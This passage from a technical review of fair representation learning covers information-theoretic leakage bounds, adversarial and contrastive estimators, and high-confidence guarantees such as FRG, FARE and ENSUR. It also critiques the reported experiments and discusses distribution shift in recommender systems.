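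$$I(z;u) \;\le\; I(z;x,u) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x,u)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x,u)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr) = C_1$$

Here q(z | x, u) is the encoder's distribution for one person, q(z) is its average over everyone, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first inequality holds because z contains at least as much information about the record and the attribute together as about the attribute alone. The second holds because KL is never negative, so dropping the subtracted term can't make the result smaller. C₁ is therefore an upper bound regardless of how well any network has trained.

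It is a very loose one, though. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one entry of a person's representation has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left(1^2 + 0.5^2 - 1 - \ln 0.5^2\right) = 0.82$$

This single entry already contributes more than 0.69 nats, the most that gender could account for, whether or not it is related to gender. This happens because I(z; x, u) equals I(z; u) + I(x; z | u), so C₁ limits both the leak and the useful information. Requiring C₁ < 0.1 would keep both below 0.1 nats, leaving the representation almost empty.

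The second candidate, C₂, uses an adversary, a network that receives z and assigns a probability to each value of u:

$$C_2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln p_\psi(u \mid z) - \ln p(u)\bigr]$$

where p_ψ is the adversary's guess and p(u) is the share of each group. C₂ is zero if z doesn't help the adversary and rises as its guesses improve. When p(u) matches the true shares,

$$C_2 = I(z;u) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u\mid z)\,\|\,p_\psi(u\mid z)\bigr)$$

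The last term is how far the adversary falls short of the best possible guesser. If this shortfall is at most ℓ, the leak is at most C₂ + ℓ, but nobody knows ℓ during training. Song and colleagues call C₂ a tighter upper bound and state that the guarantee requires an optimal adversary. Gupta and colleagues call C₂ a lower bound, which is accurate for any adversary that training can produce.

The shortfall can be as large as the leak. Suppose z is a single number that is close to 0 for every woman and, for men, close to −1 or +1 equally often. An adversary that can only decide whether larger values of z indicate a man does no better than chance, so C₂ is 0. But the true leak is 0.69 nats, and a ranker can recover everyone's gender by squaring z.

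A stakeholder can set separate limits, ε₁ on C₁ and ε₂ on C₂, and can drop either one by setting it to infinity. Song and colleagues recommend C₁ when a guarantee matters more than useful representations, and C₂ when the reverse is true. They warn that a given network may be unable to meet the smallest limits, and suggest the entropy of u as an approximation to a feasible ε₂, because I(z; u) can't exceed it. This advice needs correcting. A limit set at the entropy is always feasible, but for the same reason it restricts nothing, so the representation could still reveal everyone's gender.

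### Earlier methods as fixed multipliers

The practical version of the problem minimises the decoder's reconstruction error subject to C₁ < ε₁ and C₂ < ε₂. Each training step adjusts a multiplier for each limit, as described earlier, and updates the adversary to make its guesses more accurate. Both multipliers start at 1 and stay between 0.01 and 100, so each limit always has some weight in training, but never an unlimited amount.

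In Song and colleagues' reinterpretation, four earlier methods correspond to fixed multipliers. Three, by Zemel and colleagues (2013), Edwards and Storkey (2015) and Madras and colleagues (2018), set the multiplier on C₁ to 0 and use a ratio of hand-chosen weights as the multiplier on the fairness term. The fourth, by Louizos and colleagues (2015), sets the multiplier on C₁ to 1. The match is only approximate because these methods measure unfairness between two groups, while C₂ allows any number of groups.

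Song and colleagues also prove that the multiplier form and the constrained problem have the same optimal value, provided training can choose freely among all probability distributions. This freedom makes the problem convex, and a representation of pure noise always satisfies both limits. Real networks don't have this freedom, so evidence that training works for them has to come from experiments.

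### Experiments on three tables of personal records

The experiments used three datasets. *German* has 1,000 credit applicants, with age above or below 50 as the sensitive attribute. *Adult* has about 40,000 people from the 1994 US census, with gender as the sensitive attribute. *Health* has about 60,000 patients in 18 groups formed from nine age bands and two genders. The encoder was trained without the outcome that a later user would predict (being offered credit, earning over $50,000, or a score related to mortality). A simple classifier then learned to predict that outcome from the finished representation.

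Song and colleagues varied each limit while holding the others fixed, and C₁ and C₂ stayed within their limits across the range. On Adult, the classifier's demographic parity difference clearly rose as they loosened ε. On German the pattern was weaker, because the difference was already very low. They could not calculate it for Health, since their version of the measure compares only two groups.

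C₂ staying within its limit shows only that this adversary failed to find more. Song and colleagues therefore also estimated I(z; u) on test data, by a method that doesn't use the adversary. They did this while varying how many times the adversary updated for each update of the encoder:

| Adversary updates per encoder update | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, limit 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
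| Health, limit 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

No estimate exceeds its limit, though the first one for Adult equals it. Song and colleagues say that more adversary updates seem to bring the solution closer to the limit. This is true for Health, but the estimates for Adult move away from the limit.

The paper also compares adjustable multipliers with fixed ones. The fixed version involved training 25 models, one for each combination of five values of each multiplier. The adjustable version involved training one model for each of four values of ε₂, with ε₁ unchanged. These single runs produced more informative representations than the best models in the grid that met the same limits. The paper reports a saving of almost 25 times the computation, which is right for a stakeholder who wants one particular limit. But if the same 25 models served all four comparisons, as the description suggests,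 the whole experiment compared 25 runs with four. The advantage in information also depends on the grid being coarse, because with only five values for each multiplier, the unfairness of the best model that meets a limit may be well below that limit.

### The test with several notions of fairness

A stakeholder may want more than demographic parity. Equalised odds requires that z reveal little about the group among people with the same true outcome, and equality of opportunity requires this only among people with a positive outcome. Song and colleagues turned both into limits on information and trained one representation of Adult to satisfy everything at once. For comparison, they started every fixed multiplier at 0.1 and doubled those whose limits were broken until the model met them all, which took about 12 times the computation. The Stanford AI Lab post gives the full results, in nats:

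| | Limit | Adjustable multipliers | Fixed multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful information, I(x; z \| u) | none | 9.94 | 9.34 |
| C₁ | 10 | 9.95 | 9.39 |
| C₂ (demographic parity) | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Equalised odds | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the last two measures, so it isn't certain which figure belongs to which.)

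A representation that revealed everyone's gender could still meet the limit of 10 on C₁, because gender can account for at most 0.69 nats. All the protection in this test therefore comes from the three limits of 0.1, which rely on adversaries. C₁ is the only quantity that is an upper bound whatever the adversary does, but here it only caps the total information in z. The cap also explains most of the gain in useful information. The adjustable version used 9.95 of the 10 nats allowed and the fixed version used 9.39, a difference of 0.56, while the useful information differs by 0.60.

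The figures are also slightly inconsistent. C₁ can't be smaller than the sum of the useful information and the leak, but 9.94 + 0.08 is 10.02, and the table gives 9.95. The fixed version has the same problem, with a sum of 9.43 and a C₁ of 9.39. Rounding explains at most 0.015 of either gap, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong by an amount that matters next to a limit of 0.1. The error is most likely in the useful information, which Song and colleagues estimated by reconstructing a ten-dimensional distribution from samples.

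A separate comparison looked at the decisions of classifiers trained on the representations. LAFTR, the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues, trains for one notion of fairness at a time. The numbers are gaps between men and women, so lower is better:

| | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, all limits together | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.026 |
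| LAFTR trained for demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| LAFTR trained for equalised odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| LAFTR trained for equality of opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

Each LAFTR model is best on the fairness notion it was trained for, but two of the three do badly on another. The model with several limits is second in every column. The two methods used different classifiers, so small differences between their results mean little.

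### The contrastive estimator

C₁ is safe but counts useful information as if it were a leak, and C₂ counts only what one adversary finds. Gupta and colleagues avoid both problems by subtracting the useful part. In their setting the encoder computes z from x and random noise, so once x is known, u adds nothing about z. It follows that

$$I(z;u) = I(z;x) - I(x;z \mid u)$$

If the representation z carries 10 nats of information about a user's record, and 9.9 of them remain for someone who already knows the user's group, then z reveals 0.1 nats about the group. An upper bound on this difference requires an upper bound on the total information and a lower bound on what remains once the group is known. The distance to a prior gives the upper bound on the total, as in C₁. A decoder could give the lower bound, but it would have to reconstruct the entire record, which kept parity differences high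 in the paper's experiments.

They use a matching test instead. Take one woman's record x and the representations of M women, including her own. A learned function f scores how well each representation fits the record, and the estimate is

$$I(x;z\mid u) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{e^{f(z,x,u)}}{\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{f(z_j,x,u)}}\right]$$

Suppose M is 4, and the exponentiated scores are 9 for her own representation and 1 for each of the others. The average is 3, so the ratio is 9/3 = 3, and she contributes ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats.

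All the candidates come from the same group so that the estimate does not count what z reveals about gender. If some were men, the function could rule them out because their representations indicate "man". When all the candidates are women, gender does not help to find the right match, so the estimate counts only the information in z that distinguishes one woman from another. Sampling this way is easy when there are few groups, because the other women in the training data can serve as the candidates.

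The ratio can't exceed M, the number of candidates from the same group, so the estimate can't exceed ln M. To show that a representation with 10 nats of information leaks at most 0.1 nats, the estimate would have to reach 9.9 nats, which requires about 20,000 candidates. With fewer, the result is still a valid upper bound on the leak, but it is higher than necessary.

Gupta and colleagues also condition on the group u when they reward z for predicting the outcome y. In Adult, income is related to gender, so rewarding z for predicting income without this conditioning partly rewards it for revealing gender, which conflicts with the aim of limiting what z reveals. Rewarding I(y; z | u) removes the conflict, and in their experiments the parity difference then fell sharply with a slight loss of accuracy. They note that this approach fails when the outcome depends on whether two yes/no facts differ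 and one of them is the group. In that case, z can score perfectly on the conditional measure but be useless to anyone who doesn't know the group.

Despite the word "controllable" in the title, their method doesn't take a limit. The paper writes down the constrained problem, then trains with a fixed penalty weight β:

$$\max\ I(y;z\mid u) - \beta\,\bigl(I(z;x) - \lambda\, I(x;z\mid u)\bigr)$$

Here λ is another fixed number, not a multiplier that training adjusts. The derivation requires λ to be 1, but Gupta and colleagues set it to 2 because this worked better. With the figures above, the term in brackets is then 10 − 19.8 = −9.8, although the true leak is 0.1, so the penalised quantity is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The theorem still applies to the information in the finished representation, but that has to be measured separately. A stakeholder who wants a particular limit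 must also try several values of β. Gupta and colleagues did this by adjusting one trained model in small steps, which covered 30 values in 780 passes through the data instead of 6,000.

Gupta and colleagues tested their method on the Adult and Health datasets, with age as the only sensitive attribute for Health. They scored each method by the area over its curve of parity difference against accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Their method scored 0.307 on Adult and 0.319 on Health, compared with 0.251 and 0.202 for the fixed-multiplier version of Song and colleagues' method. On Adult, the two methods performed similarly at low parity differences, but the older one couldn't reach the higher accuracies. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to C₁ penalising useful information.

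Experiments also showed a serious weakness in some methods that rely entirely on adversaries. A classifier trained directly on the representation couldn't predict the sensitive attribute, so the representation appeared fair. After standard scaling, which shifts and stretches each entry to have mean 0 and variance 1, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary predicted it easily. Some of these representations then led to larger parity differences than an ordinary model trained with no regard for fairness. Scaling adds no information, so the representation must already have contained information about the attribute, perhaps as differences too small for the adversary to learn from. Developers routinely scale their inputs, so this could happen without anyone trying to discriminate. The problem was worst in methods that add no noise to the representation.

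### Protected groups chosen after training

All of this requires the stakeholder to know which attribute to protect. *Controllable Universal Fair Representation Learning* (CUFRL, 2023) addresses web services that supply user representations to many customers, who may each care about different groups. The method restricts the information in the representation during training, before the protected groups are chosen, so the representation has to be fair for any group a customer might choose.

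If any combination of attributes may matter, 10 attributes give 1,023 combinations to protect, and 20 give more than a million. Protecting each attribute separately is not enough. Suppose an entry of z shows whether someone is either a woman under 40 or a man over 40, and the four gender-and-age groups are equally large. The entry reveals nothing about gender alone or age alone, but it carries 0.22 nats of information about whether the person is a young woman. AdvX, an earlier recommender method described in *LEGO*, trains a separate adversary for each attribute, and neither the gender adversary nor the age adversary would detect this leak.

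CUFRL derives a bound from mutual information that covers every combination, and proves that the number of attributes training must process can fall from exponential to linear. The chain rule of information shows why this is plausible. For k attributes,

$$I(z; a_1,\dots,a_k) = I(z;a_1) + I(z;a_2\mid a_1) + \dots + I(z;a_k\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

The right side has only k terms, and a limit on their sum covers every combination, because no combination can reveal more than the full list. The second term would detect the entry about young women. But the last terms compare people who share all the earlier attributes, and 20 yes/no attributes produce over half a million such groups, many of them probably empty. A practical method therefore needs some further assumption or approximation. CUFRL's references include work on when independence between pairs of variables is almost enough for independence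 among all of them, so its proof may use that approach.

On two public datasets, CUFRL achieved a significantly better balance of accuracy and fairness than earlier methods. However, a universal limit must involve some loss, since a representation that hides every attribute contains less information about a person's tastes. In *Fairness-alignment in Data-centric Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that begins with universal fair representations, Cui (2025) argues that methods based on regularisation (adding fairness terms to training) don't deal with dynamic or personalised settings. This criticism is relevant to recommendation, which is both dynamic and personalised.

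### From personal records to user embeddings

Song et al. and Gupta et al. tested their methods on tables of personal records with a yes/no outcome to predict, not on recommendation or ranking. The same idea applies to recommendation if x is a user's history of clicks or purchases and z is the user's embedding. The score for an item is then the dot product of z and the item's vector, so a limit on z constrains every list the system computes from z.

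But ordinary embeddings lack the noise these methods depend on. Matrix factorisation gives each user one fixed vector, and C₁ grows without limit as the standard deviation in its formula shrinks to zero. A fixed vector unique to one user also identifies that user, so anyone with the right lookup table can find any of that user's attributes. Recommenders that draw the embedding from a distribution fit the theory better. According to *LEGO*, the first work to remove attributes from a recommender's representations used such a model, MultVAE, and trained it against an adversary.

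Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, bring the conditional term into recommendation. They split each user's embedding into a part S that should contain the sensitive information and a part P that should not, and minimise

$$-I(S;A) + I(S;P) - I(P;R\mid S)$$

where A is the sensitive attribute and R the record of interactions. The last term has the same purpose as I(x; z | u): it rewards P for what it says about the user's tastes beyond what S already says. Their system doesn't know A, so several language models, each prompted with a different persona, guess it from the user's history, and training estimates how often each one is wrong. Any sensitive information that the guesses miss may stay in P. The objective also has no preset limit, so it lowers the overlap between S and P without establishing how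 much is acceptable.

Recommenders can also postpone choosing which attributes to protect. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (2024) lets each user make that choice. Its method builds a separate embedding for each attribute and another for the user's tastes with those attributes removed, then combines them according to the user's choice. It uses a counterfactual standard of fairness, under which changing only the attributes the user marked as sensitive should not change the recommendations.

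*When Popularity Fails* (November 2026) uses adversaries on both user and item representations. Each adversary takes as input whether the user interacted with the item, so training removes demographic information only where it doesn't help predict the interaction. This protects accuracy but gives up part of the original argument, because information about gender that helps predict clicks can stay in the embedding, where any later ranker can use it. A fixed weight sets each adversary's strength but doesn't cap how much demographic information leaks.

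## Limits checked on held-out data

Most of the methods described so far enforce a limit on their training records, but the stakeholder cares about the people who use the system later. The gap between groups in the training records can differ by chance from the gap among those people. Suppose a model approves about half of all applicants, and its true approval rates for men and women differ by 0.05. In a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.022, so about one sample in three shows a gap below 0.04. With such a sample, a stakeholder whose limit is ε = 0.04 would accept a model that exceeds it.

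Training makes this worse because it compares many versions of a model on the same records, and some of them have a small gap on those records only by luck. In *Fair-CDA*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2023) try to make fairness carry over to new data by training on copies of each record with the gender-related features shifted towards the other gender. In their tests this gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but the method doesn't give a stakeholder an estimate of how often the limit will fail.

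A stakeholder who wants assurance that a released model will stay within the unfairness limit also has to set δ (delta), the largest acceptable chance that the method releases a model that breaks the limit. If the data can't support both numbers, the method should return no model.

The chance δ applies to datasets, not to users. With δ = 0.1, if the operator could repeat the whole procedure on 100 fresh datasets, about 10 at most would lead to the release of a model that exceeds ε. Because a refusal counts as a success, a method that refused 80 times and released 20 models, 10 of them unfair, would meet this guarantee even though half of its released models exceeded the limit. So δ is of little use without the refusal rate.

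### How FRG works

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to representations. In its method, FRG, the stakeholder chooses ε and δ. FRG then looks for an encoder that, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps the demographic parity difference at or below ε for every yes/no model built on its representations, even one designed to discriminate.

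FRG first sets aside part of the data, 10% in the experiments, for a final test. It uses the rest for what Luo and colleagues call candidate selection. This step trains an encoder to preserve as much information about each record as possible while keeping a forecast of the final test result within ε. A multiplier enforces this limit during training. Because training repeatedly reuses the same records, the forecast tends to be too optimistic, so FRG widens the forecast's confidence interval, by a factor of 2 in the main experiments.

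FRG then trains an adversary on the candidate's representations to predict the sensitive attribute. One adversary can stand in for every possible model because of an identity. If the prediction Ŷ and the group S are both 0 or 1, then

$$\Delta_{DP} = \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y, S)|}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

If a model approves 30 of 60 men (S = 1) and 12 of 40 women (S = 0), the approval rates are 50% and 30%, a gap of 0.20. The covariance between S and approval is the share of people who are both male and approved, minus the share approved times the share who are male, or 0.30 − 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.048. Dividing this by the variance of S, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, gives 0.20 again. Because the variance depends only on the population, the model with the largest disparity is also the one whose decisions have the largest covariance with gender, and an ideal adversary finds that model.

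In the final test, FRG pairs men with women from the held-out data and records the difference between the adversary's two predictions for each pair. Suppose there are 2,000 pairs, and the adversary predicts "man" for 52% of the men and 49% of the women. The measured gap is 0.03, and with δ = 0.1 the confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.056. The candidate passes a limit of 0.08 but fails a limit of 0.04, even though the measured gap is smaller, because the interval extends above 0.04. After a failure, FRG returns "no solution found" and does not try another candidate, because repeated tries on the same held-out data would eventually let one pass by luck.

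The proof makes no assumptions about how the candidate encoder is selected or trained, so the same guarantee applies to any encoder that passes the test. A poor candidate only makes refusal more likely.

### FRG against six other methods

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods. The earlier discussion of representations covered three of them: Song and colleagues' method, Gupta and colleagues' contrastive method, and LAFTR. Of the other three, ICVAE penalises an upper bound on mutual information, CFAIR trains for equal error rates, and FARE provides certificates, which are described below.

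The sensitive attribute was gender for Adult and Health, with ε from 0.04 to 0.16. For Income, a set of 195,000 Californian census records from 2018, it was marital status in five categories, with ε from 0.16 to 0.48. The researchers trained each method on 20 randomly drawn training sets, with δ fixed at 0.1. For the competing methods, they chose settings that met the limit on validation data, or came closest when none did.

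FRG met the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned a model in at least 90%. Four other methods (LAFTR, CFAIR, and those of Song and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues) could meet the limit on validation data but broke it on test data for the same task with what Luo and colleagues call a large probability. Luo and colleagues plot the failure rates by method and treat 10% as the lowest non-trivial rate. The four methods broke smaller limits more often. They failed even more often when the later model's task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself, and so did ICVAE. FARE kept the limit throughout. Among the methods that reliably kept it, FRG tended to predict best, especially at small values of ε.

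The failures probably occur because there is no safety margin. A setting with a validation gap of 0.039 passes a limit of 0.04, but its gap on new data may easily be higher. FRG's test works for any encoder, so the natural comparison would also apply it to the rivals' encoders. Without that comparison, the reported results don't show how much of FRG's benefit comes from its training and how much from its test.

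Twenty runs is also a small sample for checking a 10% failure rate. A method that fails 20% of the time would show two or fewer failures in about one in five sets of 20 runs.

Returning a model does not make it useful, either. In a harder trial on Adult, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, the result depended on how much FRG widened the interval in candidate selection:

| Widening factor | Runs that returned a model | Average AUC |
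|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0% | none |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0.59 |
| 2.25 and above | 100% | 0.50 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. At the higher settings, FRG met its guarantee by producing representations that were useless for predicting income.

### How much each assumption carries

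The guarantee assumes that the records are independent draws from the population, that the average difference between pairs is close to normally distributed, that the adversary is optimal, and that the population stays the same.

Small limits depend on the assumption of normality. FRG's final test on Adult uses about 2,500 records, about 800 of them for women. If each woman appears in one pair, Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes no particular distribution, adds about 0.086 to the measured gap. FRG could then never pass a limit of 0.04 or 0.08 on this dataset, even with a measured gap of zero. Luo and colleagues found this bound too conservative to be practical. The normal approximation seems safe here because a gap of 0.04 would affect about 30 of the 800 pairs, enough for the average to be approximately normally distributed.

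The check depends much more on the adversary, which may miss a pattern no matter how much held-out data there is. The adversary trains after the encoder is finished, so the encoder can't adapt to evade it, which is an advantage over joint adversarial training.

When groups differ in size, an adversary trained for accuracy can miss a real gap. Two thirds of the people in the Adult dataset are men. Suppose one entry of the representation is "yes" for 60% of men and 40% of women. A lender who approves everyone with a "yes" produces a gap of 0.20 in approval rates. The adversary is right 67% of the time if it answers "man" for everybody, but only 60% of the time if it follows the entry. It therefore does best by answering "man" for everybody, which gives a measured gap of zero, so the encoder passes.

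The identity requires the adversary with the largest covariance, which in this example is not the most accurate one. Luo and colleagues report that ordinary training to predict the group was sufficient in practice. But they checked this with a classifier trained on new data to predict gender using the usual accuracy-oriented loss, so the check could also miss the largest covariance. A simple remedy is to give both groups equal total weight when training the adversary.

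Luo and colleagues also tried a version that has no adversary and instead limits C₁, Song and colleagues' loose upper bound on the leak. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 on Adult, they had to keep C₁ below 0.0044 nats. The gap stayed within 0.2, but predictions made from the representations were poor.

### FARE's certificates

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for a trained adversary by restricting the encoder to a decision tree, which sorts people into a limited number of leaves by questions about their records. Everyone in a leaf gets the same representation, so the best possible adversary only has to know which group is over-represented in each leaf. The researchers can estimate that by counting.

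If BA* is the best adversary's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on men and on women, then every model built on the representation satisfies

$$\Delta_{DP} \le 2\,\mathrm{BA}^* - 1$$

In a hypothetical example, three leaves hold 50%, 30% and 20% of men, and 40%, 30% and 30% of women. The best adversary guesses "man" in the first two and "woman" in the third. It is right for 80% of men and 30% of women, so BA* is 0.55 and the bound is 0.10. A model that approves only people in the first leaf reaches this bound exactly.

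The counts come from samples, so FARE adds a margin of error for the overall group shares, the group shares in each leaf and the size of each leaf. This gives a certificate, which is an upper bound on the disparity of any later model that holds with 95% confidence. The certificate uses balanced accuracy, so unequal group sizes don't hide a leak. It doesn't rely on a normal approximation, but it does require independent records from an unchanged population.

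On the Health dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained on one encoder's representations had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 0.262, below the certificate of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 classifiers on the same representations, half of them to discriminate as much as possible, and all 24 had gaps below the certificate.

The certificates become loose as the tree grows, because each leaf has fewer people to count. In a separate test of tree size, three settings gave different weight to fairness and accuracy:

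| Setting and maximum number of leaves | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fair, 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced, 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced, 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accurate, 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

All five measured gaps are below 0.10, but only three of the certificates are. A stakeholder who wants a certified gap of at most 0.10 must accept 78.6% accuracy instead of 81.2%. Part of the difference between the last two columns is necessary, because the measured gap comes from one classifier trained for accuracy, while the certificate must also cover a classifier built to discriminate.

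FARE does not accept an ε in advance, so Luo and colleagues had to search its settings for a suitable certificate when they ran their comparison. The certificates were often several times larger than the limit they wanted, and several different limits resulted in the same certificate.

For recommendation, the tree is the bigger obstacle. The experiments allowed at most 200 leaves, so a recommender that used only each user's leaf could produce at most 200 different lists, however many users it had.

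### ENSUR's guarantees for recommended items

*ENSUR* (Bisht, Gong and Xu, 2025) applies held-out guarantees to recommendation. It uses the scores of any trained recommender and doesn't change the representation. Each user gets every item that scores above a threshold, rather than a fixed top ten, so the number of items varies. Users are split into two groups, each with its own threshold.

The operator sets two limits. The first caps each group's miss rate, which is the share of its users whose held-out item is not in their set. The second caps the difference between the two groups' hit rates or DCG scores, which give more credit for relevant items near the top. Each limit has its own confidence level. Both thresholds start high and come down until upper bounds on the miss rates and the difference are within the limits. With 1,000 users in a group, a miss limit of 20% and 90% confidence,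 the group passes once no more than about 183 users have a miss.

The guarantee applies to groups rather than individuals, so a group with a miss rate of 20% may contain people whose tastes the system misses every time.

Bisht and colleagues tested ENSUR on five base recommenders and four datasets, with both limits at 0.20 and both confidence levels at 90%. These are the averages over 20 trials for one of the recommenders, NeuMF:

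| Dataset and grouping | Misses before (group 1 / group 2) | Misses after | Hit-rate gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Office, by activity | 15.5% / 37.9% | 18.2% / 19.9% | 0.225 | 0.017 |
| Book-Crossing, by age | 14.5% / 35.9% | 18.7% / 19.1% | 0.214 | 0.004 |
| Last.fm, by region | 20.1% / 26.9% | 18.7% / 19.8% | 0.068 | 0.011 |
| MovieLens, by gender | 19.9% / 19.8% | 14.9% / 19.9% | 0.002 | 0.050 |

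The improvement for less active Amazon customers is large, but the fairness limit on hit rates probably didn't contribute to it. If both groups miss at most 20% of the time, both hit rates lie between 80% and 100%, and the gap can't exceed 0.20. The miss limit therefore already guarantees the fairness limit, apart from a small difference in confidence. On MovieLens, the gap between men and women was almost zero before ENSUR and grew to 0.050, well within the limit. A stricter fairness limit, such as 0.05, would have been a real test on the other datasets.

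The sets are also long. For NeuMF, they seem to have averaged 28 items on Amazon Office and 39 on Book-Crossing, since Bisht and colleagues gave the rival methods lists of those lengths to match ENSUR's. They sampled 50 items per user that the user had not interacted with, so sets drawn from a full catalogue would probably be much longer.

Three problems cast doubt on whether the fairness guarantee holds at its stated confidence. As printed, the formula for the upper bound on the gap divides by the number of users twice. With 1,000 users in each group and hit rates of 80%, it adds a margin of only 0.001, although chance alone typically moves the measured gap by 0.018. The proof also uses an argument that works for misses because they can only fall as sets grow, but the gap between groups can rise or fall. Finally, Bisht and colleagues report average results, not how often the limits failed.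 In one extra test on Last.fm, the average miss rate for one group was 20.1%, slightly above the limit that 90% of trials should have met.

Every user in the experiments already had other interactions in the training data, so the tests concern a known user's next choice. The paper nevertheless describes its guarantees as covering new customers, who have no history and whose scores may be much less reliable.

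Other work on prediction sets, the statistical name for sets like these, is more careful about the guarantee. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a separate cap on the expected loss for each group, for any number of non-overlapping groups. The proof assumes that the calibration users and the next user are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) limits the largest gap between any two groups and checks it separately for each favourable outcome. A job site, for example, would compare how often men's and women's sets include each type of well-paid job, because an overall hit rate would average out the gaps for individual types.

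Ensuring that the sets contain the right answer equally often for each group may not be the right goal. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites experiments with people which suggest that doing so can increase disparate impact. One plausible reason is that the group the model predicts less accurately needs longer sets, which are harder to use.

### When the population changes

Held-out data comes from the same period as the training data, so a test on it can't detect later changes. Luo and colleagues say that FRG can handle shifts in the labels of later tasks, because its limit makes no assumption about them. This is true if only the labels change and people's features stay the same, but the two often change together.

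*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that demographic parity can fail without any change to the model when the share of qualified people changes differently across groups. Suppose a model approves 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, among both men and women. If half of each group is qualified, both approval rates are 50% and the gap is zero. If 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified a few years later, the rates become 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Equalised odds still holds exactly, because it compares people with the same true outcome.

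*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) illustrates this kind of failure with census data from US states. An income classifier trained on 2014 data could have a larger parity gap and lower accuracy on 2018 data. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015, tested it on data from 2016, and found some degradation.

A stakeholder who knows roughly how the population will change can include that change in the test. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method by Giguere and colleagues that takes the future demographic proportions as exact values or ranges. It computes the upper bound for that future population and returns no model if the bound is too high. A change in the ages of the women and men can matter a great deal to the gap between their rates, but a change in the share of women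 alone doesn't affect it, because each rate is calculated within one group.

This protection leads to more refusals. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tested Shifty, Giguere and colleagues' method, under simulated demographic shift on Adult and on criminal-justice data. Shifty found no solution in up to 5 of 10 runs at a given setting. The comparison dropped those runs, so its results for Shifty cover only the runs that returned a model.

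### When recommendations change the data

Deploying a model can also cause a distribution shift, as *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* notes. Once a new recommender is running, users' histories, and the representations computed from them, start to reflect its recommendations. A test on data from before the launch therefore certifies the model only for users whose histories the old system shaped.

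What users were shown also influences their held-out choices. If women rarely see computing courses, few of them will have one as their held-out item, so recommendations that leave these courses out can still have an excellent hit rate for women.

Feedback also makes users less independent of one another. When many people choose from the same list of popular items, their outcomes become correlated. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two users' outcomes makes a sample of 1,000 users about as informative as 91 independent ones, so the correct margin is more than three times as wide as it would be for 1,000 independent users. Holding out one choice per user, as ENSUR does, avoids counting one person's similar clicks as separate evidence, but it doesn't remove this shared influence. An operator would need to collect new held-out data after launch, preferably with some items shown at random,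 and test the model again.

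## Training once and choosing the strictness afterwards

Most methods described so far train a model for one setting. If a regulator lowers the limit from 0.10 to 0.05, the operator has to retrain the model, often many times if the method uses penalty weights. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) needed 100 combinations of weights to trace the trade-off between accuracy and two kinds of fairness on a small film dataset.

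Requirements change over time. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, imagine a company that follows the guidelines in force when it launches a service, but breaks the stricter ones that replace them a few months later. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, point out that countries also have different laws on fairness, and that in some high-stakes settings, such as predicting cancer, people put accuracy first. Retraining an industrial model to meet a new requirement can take hours or even days, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Controllable Multi-Objective Re-ranking with Policy Hypernetworks*.

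Many services already retrain regularly to take in new clicks, so a new limit that takes effect next month can wait for the next run. Choosing the strictness after training helps more when several levels have to run side by side, or when a stakeholder wants to see the trade-offs at each level before choosing one.

### One shared layer and five adapters

Chen and colleagues built Cofair, the method in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, for recommenders. It starts from the representation e_u that an ordinary model has learned for user u, and passes it through three small networks:

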